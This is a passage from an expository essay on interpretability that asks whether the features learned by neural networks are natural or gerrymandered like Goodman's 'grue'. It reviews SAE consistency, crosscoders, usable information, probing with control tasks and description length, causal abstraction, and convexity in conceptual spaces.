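Many of the unshared latents were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically written description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. On average, latents that appeared in more SAEs had better descriptions, but some that appeared in only one also had good ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model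 truly uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They measured consistency as the average similarity between paired decoder vectors,

(1/n) Σ |aᵢ · bᵢ| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bᵢ‖),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the paired vectors and n is the number of pairs. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens, also using Pythia-160M, and compared three training runs for each design. The best result was about 0.80, for *TopK* SAEs, which keep only the k largest latents for each input and set the rest to zero.

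An average similarity of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of latents are shared, since the same average could result if 42% were identical and the rest had similarities of about 0.65. The overlap in Song and colleagues' study was probably higher than 42%, because 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, most of them well above it. But their SAEs were half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, which tends to increase overlap, and they selected the training settings that gave the most consistent results. They also found TopK SAEs more consistent than those trained with a penalty on total activity, whereas Paulo and Belrose found them less consistent.

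Consistency depended strongly on how often a latent was active. In the TopK SAEs, average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest latents, 0.84 for the largest frequency group and 0.96 for the most frequent latents. Pairs with similar vectors also had similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of paired latents' descriptions from 1 to 10, pairs with vector similarities above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and those below about 0.11 averaged 1.71.

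Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose that every activation is a sum of at most k directions from a dictionary, and that no two different sums give the same activation. Then, with sufficiently varied data, only one dictionary is possible, apart from the order and scale of its directions. Sparsity is the criterion for choosing between dictionaries. If "cat" and "car" rarely occur together, most images with either need only one of those two directions, but would need both cat+car and cat−car.

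In an artificial dataset with 16 known features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs with 16 latents recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. In other artificial data with 80 true features, SAEs with 160 latents matched the features well (0.95) but agreed less with one another (0.77), because several latents could represent the same feature about equally well. Poor agreement between two SAEs therefore does not prove that either is wrong.

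Good agreement does not show that the features are natural either. Both studies varied the SAE's seed but used the same underlying network. If that network had a frequently used direction for grue, a reliable SAE should find it with every seed. Consistency across seeds tests the SAE, but testing whether a feature depends on one network requires comparing several.

### Features shared by different models

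The usual tool for this comparison is a *crosscoder*, an SAE that learns one dictionary for several sets of activations. Barez and colleagues describe crosscoders that cover several layers of one model and mention studies that use them to find features shared by different models. In the version for two models, both models process the same text. The crosscoder combines their activations, h_A and h_B, into one list of latents z, and then rebuilds each model's activations with a separate decoder:

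z = σ(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + b), h_A ≈ D_A z, h_B ≈ D_B z,

where σ sets most of the latents to zero.

Researchers decide whether a latent is shared by comparing the lengths of its directions in the two decoders. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a score based on this comparison, corrected for differences in model width. A latent that both models use equally scores 1/2 for each, and one that only the first model uses scores close to 1 for that model and close to 0 for the other. With more than two models, a score above 1/2 means one model dominates.

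The training method can bias these scores in either direction. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* avoids a penalty on total activity because such penalties can make shared features look specific to one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), however, points out that standard crosscoders favour shared features. A latent that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error more than a latent that helps with only one model's, so a high proportion of shared latents may partly reflect the training objective.

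A crosscoder can also show complete agreement between a network that stores colour and one that stores grue, and better training would not fix this. In the running example, one network stores (c, d) and the other stores (g, d), with each value coded as +1 or −1. A crosscoder could learn four latents, one for each combination of colour and time. Only one latent would be active on any input, and the four would be enough to rebuild both networks' activations exactly. Each latent's directions would have the same length in both decoders, so all four would score 1/2. These scores would reflect the four cases that both networks distinguish, but not the different ways the networks group them.

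### The no-miracles argument

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that features common to many successful networks probably correspond to something real. They adapt the *no-miracles argument* from the philosophy of science. Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if scientific theories weren't at least approximately true. For example, we have good reason to believe in electrons because theories that refer to them make so many accurate predictions.

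Trained networks make accurate predictions about cases outside their training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this would be an extraordinary coincidence if a network's internal variables didn't correspond, at least roughly, to things and regularities in the world. They argue similarly that an explanation of a network probably describes how the network works if it correctly predicts the activations at each layer and how changing them affects the output. They suggest that the argument might also explain the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' proposal that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become larger and more accurate.

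One objection is that the argument ignores how common true theories are to begin with. Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, calls this a base-rate fallacy. Suppose that 95% of networks with natural features succeed, but only 20% of those without them do. If just 10% of networks have natural features, the probability that a successful network has them is

0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.35.

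Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dawid and Hartmann's version of the argument, which is meant to avoid the fallacy by using the overall success rate to estimate the base rate. If half of all networks succeeded, 40% of all networks would need to have natural features, and the probability that a successful network has them would rise to 76%. Howson, writing before this version appeared, doubted that any version could be rescued. It is also unclear which neural networks to count, since researchers discard many failures and train the rest until they succeed.

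*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) argues for the weaker conclusion that predictive success supports the existence of "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were about something. This conclusion doesn't require showing that a network's internal states refer to anything in the world.

The no-miracles argument faces a more serious difficulty when applied to features. In the running example, the networks that store (c, d) and (g, d) have exactly the same information, so with suitable later layers they can make the same predictions. If both always succeed, their success is no reason to think that one has more natural features than the other. The argument may show that a successful network has captured real structure, but not that its individual features divide that structure naturally.

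Agreement between networks doesn't necessarily fill this gap. Many networks are unlikely to settle on grue by chance, but they may agree because they have something in common other than the truth. For example, one team reported that SAE features matched well across neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose then learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed, and they think the positive results probably depended on this.

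Shared data and architecture can have the same effect. If nearly all the cows in a popular image collection stand on grass, many networks may learn a feature that mixes cows with grass. Networks that process images in small patches may also agree on features that happen to fit inside a patch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss whether all sufficiently large networks learn the same concepts, and say this may hold only for networks with the same training data or the same task.

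Agreement between networks is stronger evidence that a feature is natural when the networks differ in more ways. If a feature appears in networks with different seeds, we can rule out an accident of initialisation, but not a quirk of the data. To rule that out, we would have to find the feature in networks trained on separately collected data, preferably with different architectures. Even then, the datasets might all lack the cases in which the natural and gerrymandered features differ. If every dataset contained only daytime photographs, for example, adding more networks could not distinguish green from a grue-like feature that matches green only by day.

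## Description length and information usable by a given reader

Two networks can share a feature and still store it in a form that is hard to use. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how hard it is to recover a feature from a network's internal values. They count the symbols in a rule or the bits needed to send a set of labels, or they measure the information that a limited *reader*, such as a linear probe, can extract.

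### Formula length

Suppose that formulas can combine c and d with AND, OR and NOT, and count *literals*, the appearances of a variable with or without NOT. Since green is 0, green takes one literal, "NOT c". Grue takes four:

(NOT c AND NOT d) OR (c AND d).

In the vocabulary {g, d}, grue takes one literal, "NOT g", and green takes four. Allowing XOR in formulas shortens the longer definition to two literals, which reduces the gap from three literals to one. The choice of language determines which concept is simpler, just as it determines the constant in Kolmogorov complexity.

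One way to fix the vocabulary is to use concepts that people have already labelled. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, did this for a network that classifies scenes. They used images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts and colours. For each of 512 neurons, they marked the image positions with the top 0.5% of its activations. They then looked for a formula L that picked out the same positions N, using the *intersection over union*,

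IoU = |N ∩ L| / |N ∪ L|,

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Their search starts with single concepts, extends the ten best formulas by one concept at a time, and keeps the ten best results.

Mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, with little improvement after that. The best single label for one neuron was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that listed various sports grounds and excluded football fields reached 0.17. Mu and Andreas don't combine length and fit into one score. *CoSy* (2024) points out that the researcher sets the length beforehand and that the method needs images with marked regions, which largely limits it to convolutional networks.

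Formula length did not show which neurons were gerrymandered. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones. The formulas "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" and "operating room OR castle OR bathroom" are equally long, but the neuron with the first formula was detecting vertical rails, for which the vocabulary had no word. Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 28 were like this. The words in their formulas had no obvious connection, and a person had to look at the images to find the common pattern.

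The search also can never produce a formula for grue, because it adds one concept at a time. A formula that ends in "AND day" is false at night whatever the colour, and one that ends in "OR day" is true by day whatever the colour, but grue depends on colour at both times. If the four combinations of colour and time are equally common, the best available description of a perfect grue detector is something like "green OR night", with an IoU of 2/3, however long the formula.

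Later versions improve the search for formulas. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) finds formulas for several ranges of a neuron's activation, not only the highest values, and proves that its shortcut never misses the best extension of the formulas it has kept. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) aims to guarantee that its formulas are optimal, assuming that no operator outputs true when both of its inputs are false. Even with a better search, the formulas can't use a concept that is missing from the vocabulary, such as "vertical rails".

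A close match between a neuron and a formula can even be a sign of poor performance. In the scene classifier, neurons with a higher IoU tended to be active on images that the network classified correctly (a correlation of 0.31). Mu and Andreas found the opposite in a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. There, the network tended to be less accurate when neurons with a higher IoU were active (a correlation of −0.60). Many of these neurons followed crude rules about words. For example, one was active when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not the second, and it pushed the network towards answering "contradiction". That rule is short when written in English words, but it is a poor guide to whether two sentences conflict.

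### Information that a limited reader can use

Instead of counting symbols, we can limit the reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a *predictive family* V as a set of functions that take either an observation X or nothing, and assign a probability to each value of Y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average cost that any function f in the family can approach,

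H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)], over all f in V,

and the *usable information*, or *V-information*, is the reduction in uncertainty that comes from seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest expected log loss that a reader in V can achieve when predicting Y without X. V must allow a reader to ignore X, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, usable information measures how much of the variance in Y a linear regression can explain.

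An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its author's plans as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it has almost no usable information for an ordinary reader. Decrypting it creates usable information, whereas processing can never increase mutual information. Usable information also depends on direction, since a message may be easy to encrypt but very hard to decrypt. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same idea to learned representations, noting that a highly non-linear encoding may have high mutual information with a feature but little usable information about it.

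Consider a logistic reader of colour and time,

p(Y = 1) = σ(a + w₁c + w₂d), where σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

To read green, the reader can put a large weight on c and none on d, which brings its predictions as close to certainty as we like, so the usable information about green is 1 bit. To read grue, it needs low scores a + w₁c + w₂d for the two grue cases and high scores for the two bleen cases. But the two scores in each pair add up to 2a + w₁ + w₂, so lowering one pair's total lowers the other's by the same amount. The reader can therefore do no better than give every case a probability of 50%, and the usable information about grue is 0 bits.

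If we add g as a third coordinate, the usable information about grue rises from 0 bits to 1, even though c and d already determine g. Adding the product cd (c AND d) instead works equally well, because g = c + d − 2cd. Mutual information would be 1 bit in every cell of the table.

| Coordinates | Usable information about green | Usable information about grue |
|---|---|---|
| c, d | 1 | 0 |
| g, d | 0 | 1 |
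| c, d, g | 1 | 1 |
| c, d, c AND d | 1 | 1 |
| One unit for each of the four combinations | 1 | 1 |

Low usable information and high synergy are different properties. The output of AND has synergy between its inputs, c and d, under most of the measures above, but a logistic reader can extract all 0.81 bits about the output from them, because a single threshold on c + d separates the case where both inputs are 1 from the other three.

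A linear reader has two limitations. It can undo any invertible linear mixing, so it gets exactly as much information about cats from cat + car and cat − car as from separate coordinates for cat and car. It also loses its ability to distinguish natural groupings from arbitrary ones when a layer has many units. With one unit for each combination of cat and car, the reader can assign any score to any of the four cases, so every grouping of them is equally easy to read. Layers in real networks often have hundreds or thousands of units, so researchers need a way to tell how many arbitrary groupings a probe could read from them.

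### Probes for arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by training probes on made-up labels. Their probes used the vectors that ELMo, an early language model, produces for each word in a sentence, and assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. Each tag covered an arbitrary collection of words, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

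| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large one does nearly as well on random tags. Even the linear probe gets 71% of the random tags right, so its high accuracy on a category is weak evidence that the category is natural. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer had 96.6% accuracy on parts of speech, slightly lower than the first layer, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps the probe memorise tags.

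Random tags may be too different from real ones to make a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has the same tag everywhere in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for new words.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity was misleading. One type of probe reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test had found the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation can't contain information about random labels. A representation that identifies each word contains everything needed to look up its random tag, so success on the control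 task doesn't come entirely from the probe.

A control task is more informative if it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether *patching*, or copying in, a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe might have learned only where a state came from. To check, the study shuffled the real labels among states from the same position and trained new probes. The original probes' AUROC was higher on average by 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. The difference was positive for all 50 probes at the layers the study focused on, so position alone can't explain their success.

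### The cost of learning to read a feature

A control task tests whether a probe can learn arbitrary labels, but doesn't measure how much effort this takes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) introduces *description-length probing*, which measures the effort by treating a probe as part of a code. A sender and a receiver both have the representations of n words, but only the sender has the labels. The *description length* is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

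With the *online code*, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first t₁ labels cost log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both people then train the same probe on these labels, using the same procedure and random seed, and use its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain it on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. The total is

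L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their representations),

where θᵢ stands for the weights of the probe trained on the first i blocks. Nobody has to send the weights, but a feature that takes many examples to learn still costs more, because the early predictions are poor. Voita and Titov also use a *variational code*, which sends the weights explicitly at limited precision and adds their cost to that of the labels.

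Suppose an online code is used to send the labels of 1,000 observations, 250 for each combination of colour and time. A reader that looks only at c predicts each label from how often it has occurred with that value of c, using Laplace's rule (which adds one to each count). A run of m identical labels then takes log₂(m + 1) bits. The labels for green take 2 log₂ 501, or about 18 bits, but the labels for grue take about 1,008 bits, slightly more than the 1,000 needed to send them without a reader. If the reader instead keeps separate counts for each combination of c and d, it learns grue as fast as green, and each set of labels takes 4 log₂ 251, or about 32 bits.

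Description length separated real tags from random ones more reliably than accuracy did on ELMo. The lengths here are for the online code, in thousands of bits. Layer 0 represents each word without its context.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
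| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but encoding the random tags took about 1.7 times as many bits. Accuracy at this layer was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The variational code also removes unneeded neurons from the probe. At layer 0, it kept 33 inputs to the second weight layer and 49 to the third for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random tags.

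Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version whose upper layers had random weights. For one set of part-of-speech labels, the layer 1 probe was 97.8% accurate on the trained model and 95.7% on the random one, but the online code was about 50% longer for the random model (294,000 bits compared with 192,000). However, for deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for layer 2 was slightly shorter with random weights.

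These tests show that description length can distinguish a rule from a long list of unrelated facts. Grue is a harder case, because it is arbitrary but still has a short rule. A reader that can combine colour and time needs no more bits to learn grue than to learn green. It needs only 14 bits more to learn grue than a reader that already knows to look at c needs to learn green.

### Complexity across the layers of an image model

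Probing several layers reveals how much processing a network does before a feature becomes easy to read. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, used V-information to score 10,000 features of ResNet50, an image classifier, trained on the ImageNet collection. The features were directions in the penultimate layer, about five times as many as its neurons. For a feature z and an image x, they define

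K(z, x) = 1 − (1/n) Σ I_V(f_ℓ(x) → z),

where f_ℓ(x) is the activity at layer ℓ, n is the number of layers, and V is a family of linear probes. A higher score means a more complex feature. If a four-layer network made colour fully readable at every layer and grue only at the last, then with usable information on a scale from 0 to 1, colour would score 0 and grue 0.75.

The images are the reference here, because relabelling the network's internal units doesn't change the pixels. The simplest features included detectors for sky, sea, lines and watermarks, while the most complex included detectors for ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs. These are all recognisable concepts, so a high score means that a feature takes a lot of processing, not that it is gerrymandered. A simple feature can also be a bad one to rely on, such as a watermark when identifying an animal.

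Fel and colleagues tested when the network learned these features by trying to read them from its penultimate layer at earlier points in training. More complex features tended to become readable later, with a correlation of nearly 0.5. Once computed, simple features mostly reached the final layers through the network's *residual connections*, which pass activity forward unchanged. Complex features developed gradually through both these connections and the layers' own computations.

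Importance here means the average size of a feature's contribution to the network's class scores. After one pass through the training data, a feature's importance had no clear relation to its complexity. By the end of training, the network relied more on simple features. The most important 1% of features also became simpler over time, as the network learned to make them readable at earlier layers.

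These results come from one network, and the score relies on the assumption that each layer makes a feature as easy as possible for a linear probe to read. If a layer stores a feature in some other, intermediate form, the score overstates the feature's complexity. Fel and colleagues say that the assumption clearly fails early in training, since some complex features could have had simpler representations. Important features may therefore appear to become simpler partly because their format changes from one that linear probes can't read to one that they can.

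### Choosing a sparse autoencoder by description length

Description length can also help researchers choose between dictionaries of features. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) treat an SAE as a code for sending a network's activations. For each token, the sender has to say which latents are active and how strongly. An upper bound on the cost is

L₀(B + log₂ D) bits,

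where L₀ is the number of active latents, D is the total number, and B is the number of bits for each strength. Sending the decoder costs extra, but this is a one-off cost that becomes negligible with enough data.

One SAE for the language model GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, of which about 65 are active at a time. With 7 bits for each strength, the SAE's description takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one was ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but they seem to have multiplied the 7 bits for strength by the number of bits that identify the latent, instead of adding the two. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE needs. The comparison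 favors the SAE somewhat, because it preserves only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the alternatives preserve all of it.

They tested the idea on handwritten digits by comparing SAEs that had the same reconstruction error. SAEs with many latents and few active at once learned features that looked like whole digits from the dataset. Those with few latents and many active at once learned small fragments of digits. The SAE with the shortest description learned strokes that could appear in several digits.

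Minimizing description length can also discourage unnecessary feature splitting in an SAE. Suppose properties A and B are independent and each is present half the time. An SAE could use one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three latents are sparser, with an average of 0.75 active instead of 1. But if the sender encodes each latent separately, the description length is the sum of the latents' entropies, which is 2.43 bits for three latents and 2 bits for two. If A and B nearly always occur together, the three latents can give a shorter description, which justifies a separate latent for "both".

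The sum of the entropies does not distinguish colour from grue, because c and d together take 2 bits, as do g and d. The difference comes from the decoder. Suppose a network's activations are cv₁ + dv₂, where v₁ and v₂ are different directions. A linear decoder can rebuild them exactly from c and d, but not from g and d, because c = g + d − 2gd contains a product. If the network had stored g along v₁ instead, the decoder could rebuild the activations exactly from g and d, but not from c and d. The SAE's reference is therefore how the network arranges its activations.

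The number of bits needed can also depend on how common each feature is. If 90% of things were green and 90% of observations took place by day, independently, encoding c and d separately would take 0.94 bits. Encoding g and d separately would take 1.15, because g and d would be dependent and separate codes waste bits on dependent variables. If 90% of things were instead grue, independently of the time of day, g and d would take fewer bits than c and d.

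### Readers without limits

All these measures restrict the reader, because an unrestricted reader could identify the input from almost any layer and then compute any property of it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same problem arises when researchers test what a network uses instead of what a probe can read.

*Causal abstraction* is a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher chooses an invertible *alignment map* that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable in the algorithm. In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, replaces one variable's coordinates in the first run with those from the second, maps the result back to ordinary activations and completes the first run. If the output always matches what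 the algorithm would produce after the same replacement, the algorithm passes the test.

A network that warns swimmers about grue jellyfish might store only colour (c) and time of day (d) in some layer. An alignment map can rewrite (c, d) as (g, d), where g records whether the jellyfish is grue. If we replace the g of a green jellyfish by day with that of a blue jellyfish by day, mapping back gives c = 1 and d = 0, the values for a blue jellyfish by day. The network then reports a harmless jellyfish, just as an algorithm with an internal variable for grue would. An algorithm with variables for colour and time also matches the network under interventions on the original coordinates. The interventions therefore give no reason to prefer one description to the other.

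Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm passes for any network if five assumptions hold:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- For every layer and every output, some activations at that layer would lead to that output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
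- The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm.

The proof relies on a map built with perfect knowledge of both the activations and the rest of the network. Such a map can recover which inputs the activations came from and replace them with activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. They also accept that some of the assumptions can fail, for example because the design of a language model's output layer may make certain outputs impossible.

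In practice, finding the maps did not require perfect knowledge. In one experiment, a small network received four vectors and had to decide whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did, which combines two yes-or-no facts in the same way as grue. Algorithms that computed one or both matches scored much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones when the maps were linear, but almost perfectly at every layer when the maps were non-linear. The most complex maps scored above 80% even for networks with random weights.

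The team then tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million did not. Non-linear maps still aligned the same algorithm with all four, and the match was perfect when the models had random weights. In these cases the map must have supplied much of the solution.

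Testing the maps on new sentences did not expose the problem when the names were familiar, but the maps failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common. Requiring a map to generalise to new names rules out some memorised solutions, but not grue. The map from (c, d) to (g, d) is a simple rule that works for all four cases, so there is no new case on which it could fail.

### Whether linear readers are the right class

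A common reply is that readers should be linear because networks read linearly. Each neuron in an ordinary layer first takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so a linearly readable feature is available to the next layer in one step. This would be a good answer to Goodman, since the network's design would determine the reference, rather than the researcher's vocabulary.

The Pythia experiments offer some support. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the success of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance, whereas the most complex map was almost perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear view, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did, so they too may have learned part of the task.

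The argument works best for the penultimate layer of a classifier, where the class scores are weighted sums of the activations. Earlier in a network, each weighted sum passes through a non-linear function, and later neurons combine the results. With the common function ReLU(v), which replaces negative numbers with 0,

g = ReLU(c + d) − 2 ReLU(c + d − 1).

Two neurons and one further weighted sum are therefore enough to compute grue from colour and time. A linear reader finds no information about grue in the original layer, but the network needs only this small computation to act on grue. Sutter and colleagues also cite several studies that found particular concepts encoded non-linearly, which a linear reader could miss altogether.

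Linear readers can also recover features that the network didn't learn. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe read most of the random tags, which ELMo can't have learned because the researchers invented them after it was trained. If a linear probe can read a feature, the next layer could use it, but this doesn't show that it does. The same applies to XORs of unrelated properties in language models, if a linear probe can read them.

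Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear features and explicitly trading off complexity against accuracy elsewhere. Even where linear readers are appropriate, they show only which features are convenient for the network. For example, if a network stores only g in a layer to warn swimmers about jellyfish, a linear probe of that layer would correctly show that grue is easier to read than green.

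## Convexity of a concept's region

A linear probe can read a feature if a flat boundary separates the feature's cases from all others. Peter Gärdenfors, the cognitive scientist from whom Scorzato adapted his convexity requirement, proposed a different geometrical test, in which a natural property includes whatever lies between its cases. If two shades are red, for example, any shade between them should be red too. The test needs a space in which "between" has a meaning, and most disputes about it concern the choice of space.

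### Conceptual spaces

Gärdenfors represents things as points in a *conceptual space*, where similar things are close together. The dimensions of the space are qualities such as temperature, pitch and hue. Dimensions that belong together form a *domain*; for example, hue, saturation and lightness make up the domain of colour. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2021), in *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that researchers often build such a space by asking people how dissimilar pairs of things seem, then looking for an arrangement of points whose distances match the answers.

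In a space with several dimensions, a region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In symbols, if x and y are in the region, so is

tx + (1 − t)y, for every t from 0 to 1.

Gärdenfors's criterion is that a natural property fills a convex region of a single domain. A richer concept such as "apple" combines regions from several domains, including colour, shape and taste, weighted by how much each domain matters.

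Convex regions suit a learner with few examples. Suppose the learner remembers one typical case, or *prototype*, for each category and assigns anything new to the nearest prototype. The points closer to one prototype than to another lie on one side of a flat boundary, in a region called a half-space. Each category's region is the overlap of several half-spaces, so it is convex, because half-spaces are convex and any overlap of convex regions is convex.

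There is some evidence that people's categories are convex. In a study that Bechberger and Kühnberger describe, 62 people rated the visual similarity of 60 line drawings from 12 categories. Categories whose members look alike, such as birds, formed small convex regions that didn't overlap. But each category had only about five drawings, and groups that small can easily avoid overlapping in a space with several dimensions.

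### Grue on a square

Gärdenfors applied the criterion to grue in 1990. As Täljedal recounts in *Conceptual Space and Projectibility*, Gärdenfors added time to the circle of colours, which turns it into a tube. Grue fills the green part of the tube before the switch date and the blue part after it. A straight line from an early green point to a late blue one usually turns blue before the switch date or stays green after it, so it leaves the grue region.

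In the running example, we can draw a square with colour c on one axis and time d on the other. The grue cases, (0, 0) and (1, 1), are at opposite corners, and the bleen cases, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at the other two. Both pairs have the same midpoint, (½, ½), which could represent a turquoise thing at dusk. If both regions were convex, that thing would be both grue and bleen, which is impossible. The regions for green and blue can both be convex, because each can fill half of the square.

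This argument doesn't show which of the two regions isn't convex. Grue could fill a diagonal band across the square, which is convex, and leave two separate corners for bleen. The result matches the one for a logistic reader, because a flat boundary can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap, and no flat boundary separates grue from bleen. The two tests can differ for other features. On a temperature scale, "lukewarm" is convex and "not lukewarm" isn't, but a linear probe with a single threshold can't classify either perfectly.

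Gärdenfors's framework supports a stronger argument, because it adds up the distances in different domains. On this measure, a point is between two others if going through it doesn't make the route longer. Going from green by day to blue by night, the two grue cases, takes two steps, one in colour and one in time. Going through green by night, a bleen case, still takes two steps, so it is between the two grue cases. In the same way, each grue case is between the two bleen cases, so neither region is convex. This argument doesn't require any colour between green and blue or any time between day and night. The region for green passes this test, because no blue case is between green by day and green by night.

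Both arguments depend on the choice of axes. If we redraw the square with axes g and d, the green cases are at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the blue cases at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both arguments now count against green and blue. Gärdenfors acknowledged that one can build a space in which grue is convex. Täljedal draws one, using a colour circle with sectors such as "grue", "bleen" and "yellet" (yellow before the date and violet after it). Each sector has the same neighbours before and after the date. Gärdenfors replies that a legitimate space has natural dimensions, and that these don't include grue. Täljedal objects that this choice of dimensions excludes grue before anyone applies the convexity test.

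That is a fair objection to convexity as a complete answer to Goodman. It is weaker if the space is determined by something other than the researcher's vocabulary, such as people's judgements of similarity. In a trained network, the activations supply the space, and a researcher can test whether a category is convex there without deciding in advance which properties are natural.

### Objections and replies

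Täljedal also argues that we make reliable predictions with properties that aren't convex. A fragile glass is whole after a weak impact and broken after a strong one. On a plot of the glass's condition against the force of the impact, "fragile" combines two conditions, much as grue combines two colours. Plots for "mortal" and "inflammable" have the same shape. A defender of convexity could instead plot the force needed to break each object. Fragile objects would then fill the low end of a single scale, which is a convex region. But choosing the dimension that gives the right answer makes the criterion harder to test.

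He also suggests that grue may be a respectable predicate. Seeing one green emerald doesn't confirm that emeralds are grue, just as seeing one living man doesn't confirm that men are mortal, because in both cases we would have to observe the change. But Goodman's definition doesn't require a grue emerald to change colour, and in the day-and-night version a single observation of colour and time is enough.

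Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, argues that all of Gärdenfors's arguments for convexity rest on controversial assumptions. For example, the idea that categories have prototypes supports only the weaker requirement that regions be *star-shaped*, meaning that the straight line from some central point to any other point in the region stays inside it. Gärdenfors agrees that prototypes alone require no more than this, but replies that he proposed convexity as an empirical hypothesis, and that a long list of possible counterexamples shows how much it predicts. This is a reasonable defence of a theory about human concepts, but a regularity in how people group things doesn't by itself justify their preference for green over grue.

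Convexity is also awkward for qualities that vary together. Suppose we want a region for children of normal height for their age, and we measure distance by adding the differences in age and height. A toddler as tall as a typical ten-year-old is then between a typical toddler and a typical ten-year-old, so a convex region would have to include this very unusual child. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2018) uses star-shaped regions with gradual boundaries instead, partly to represent correlations.

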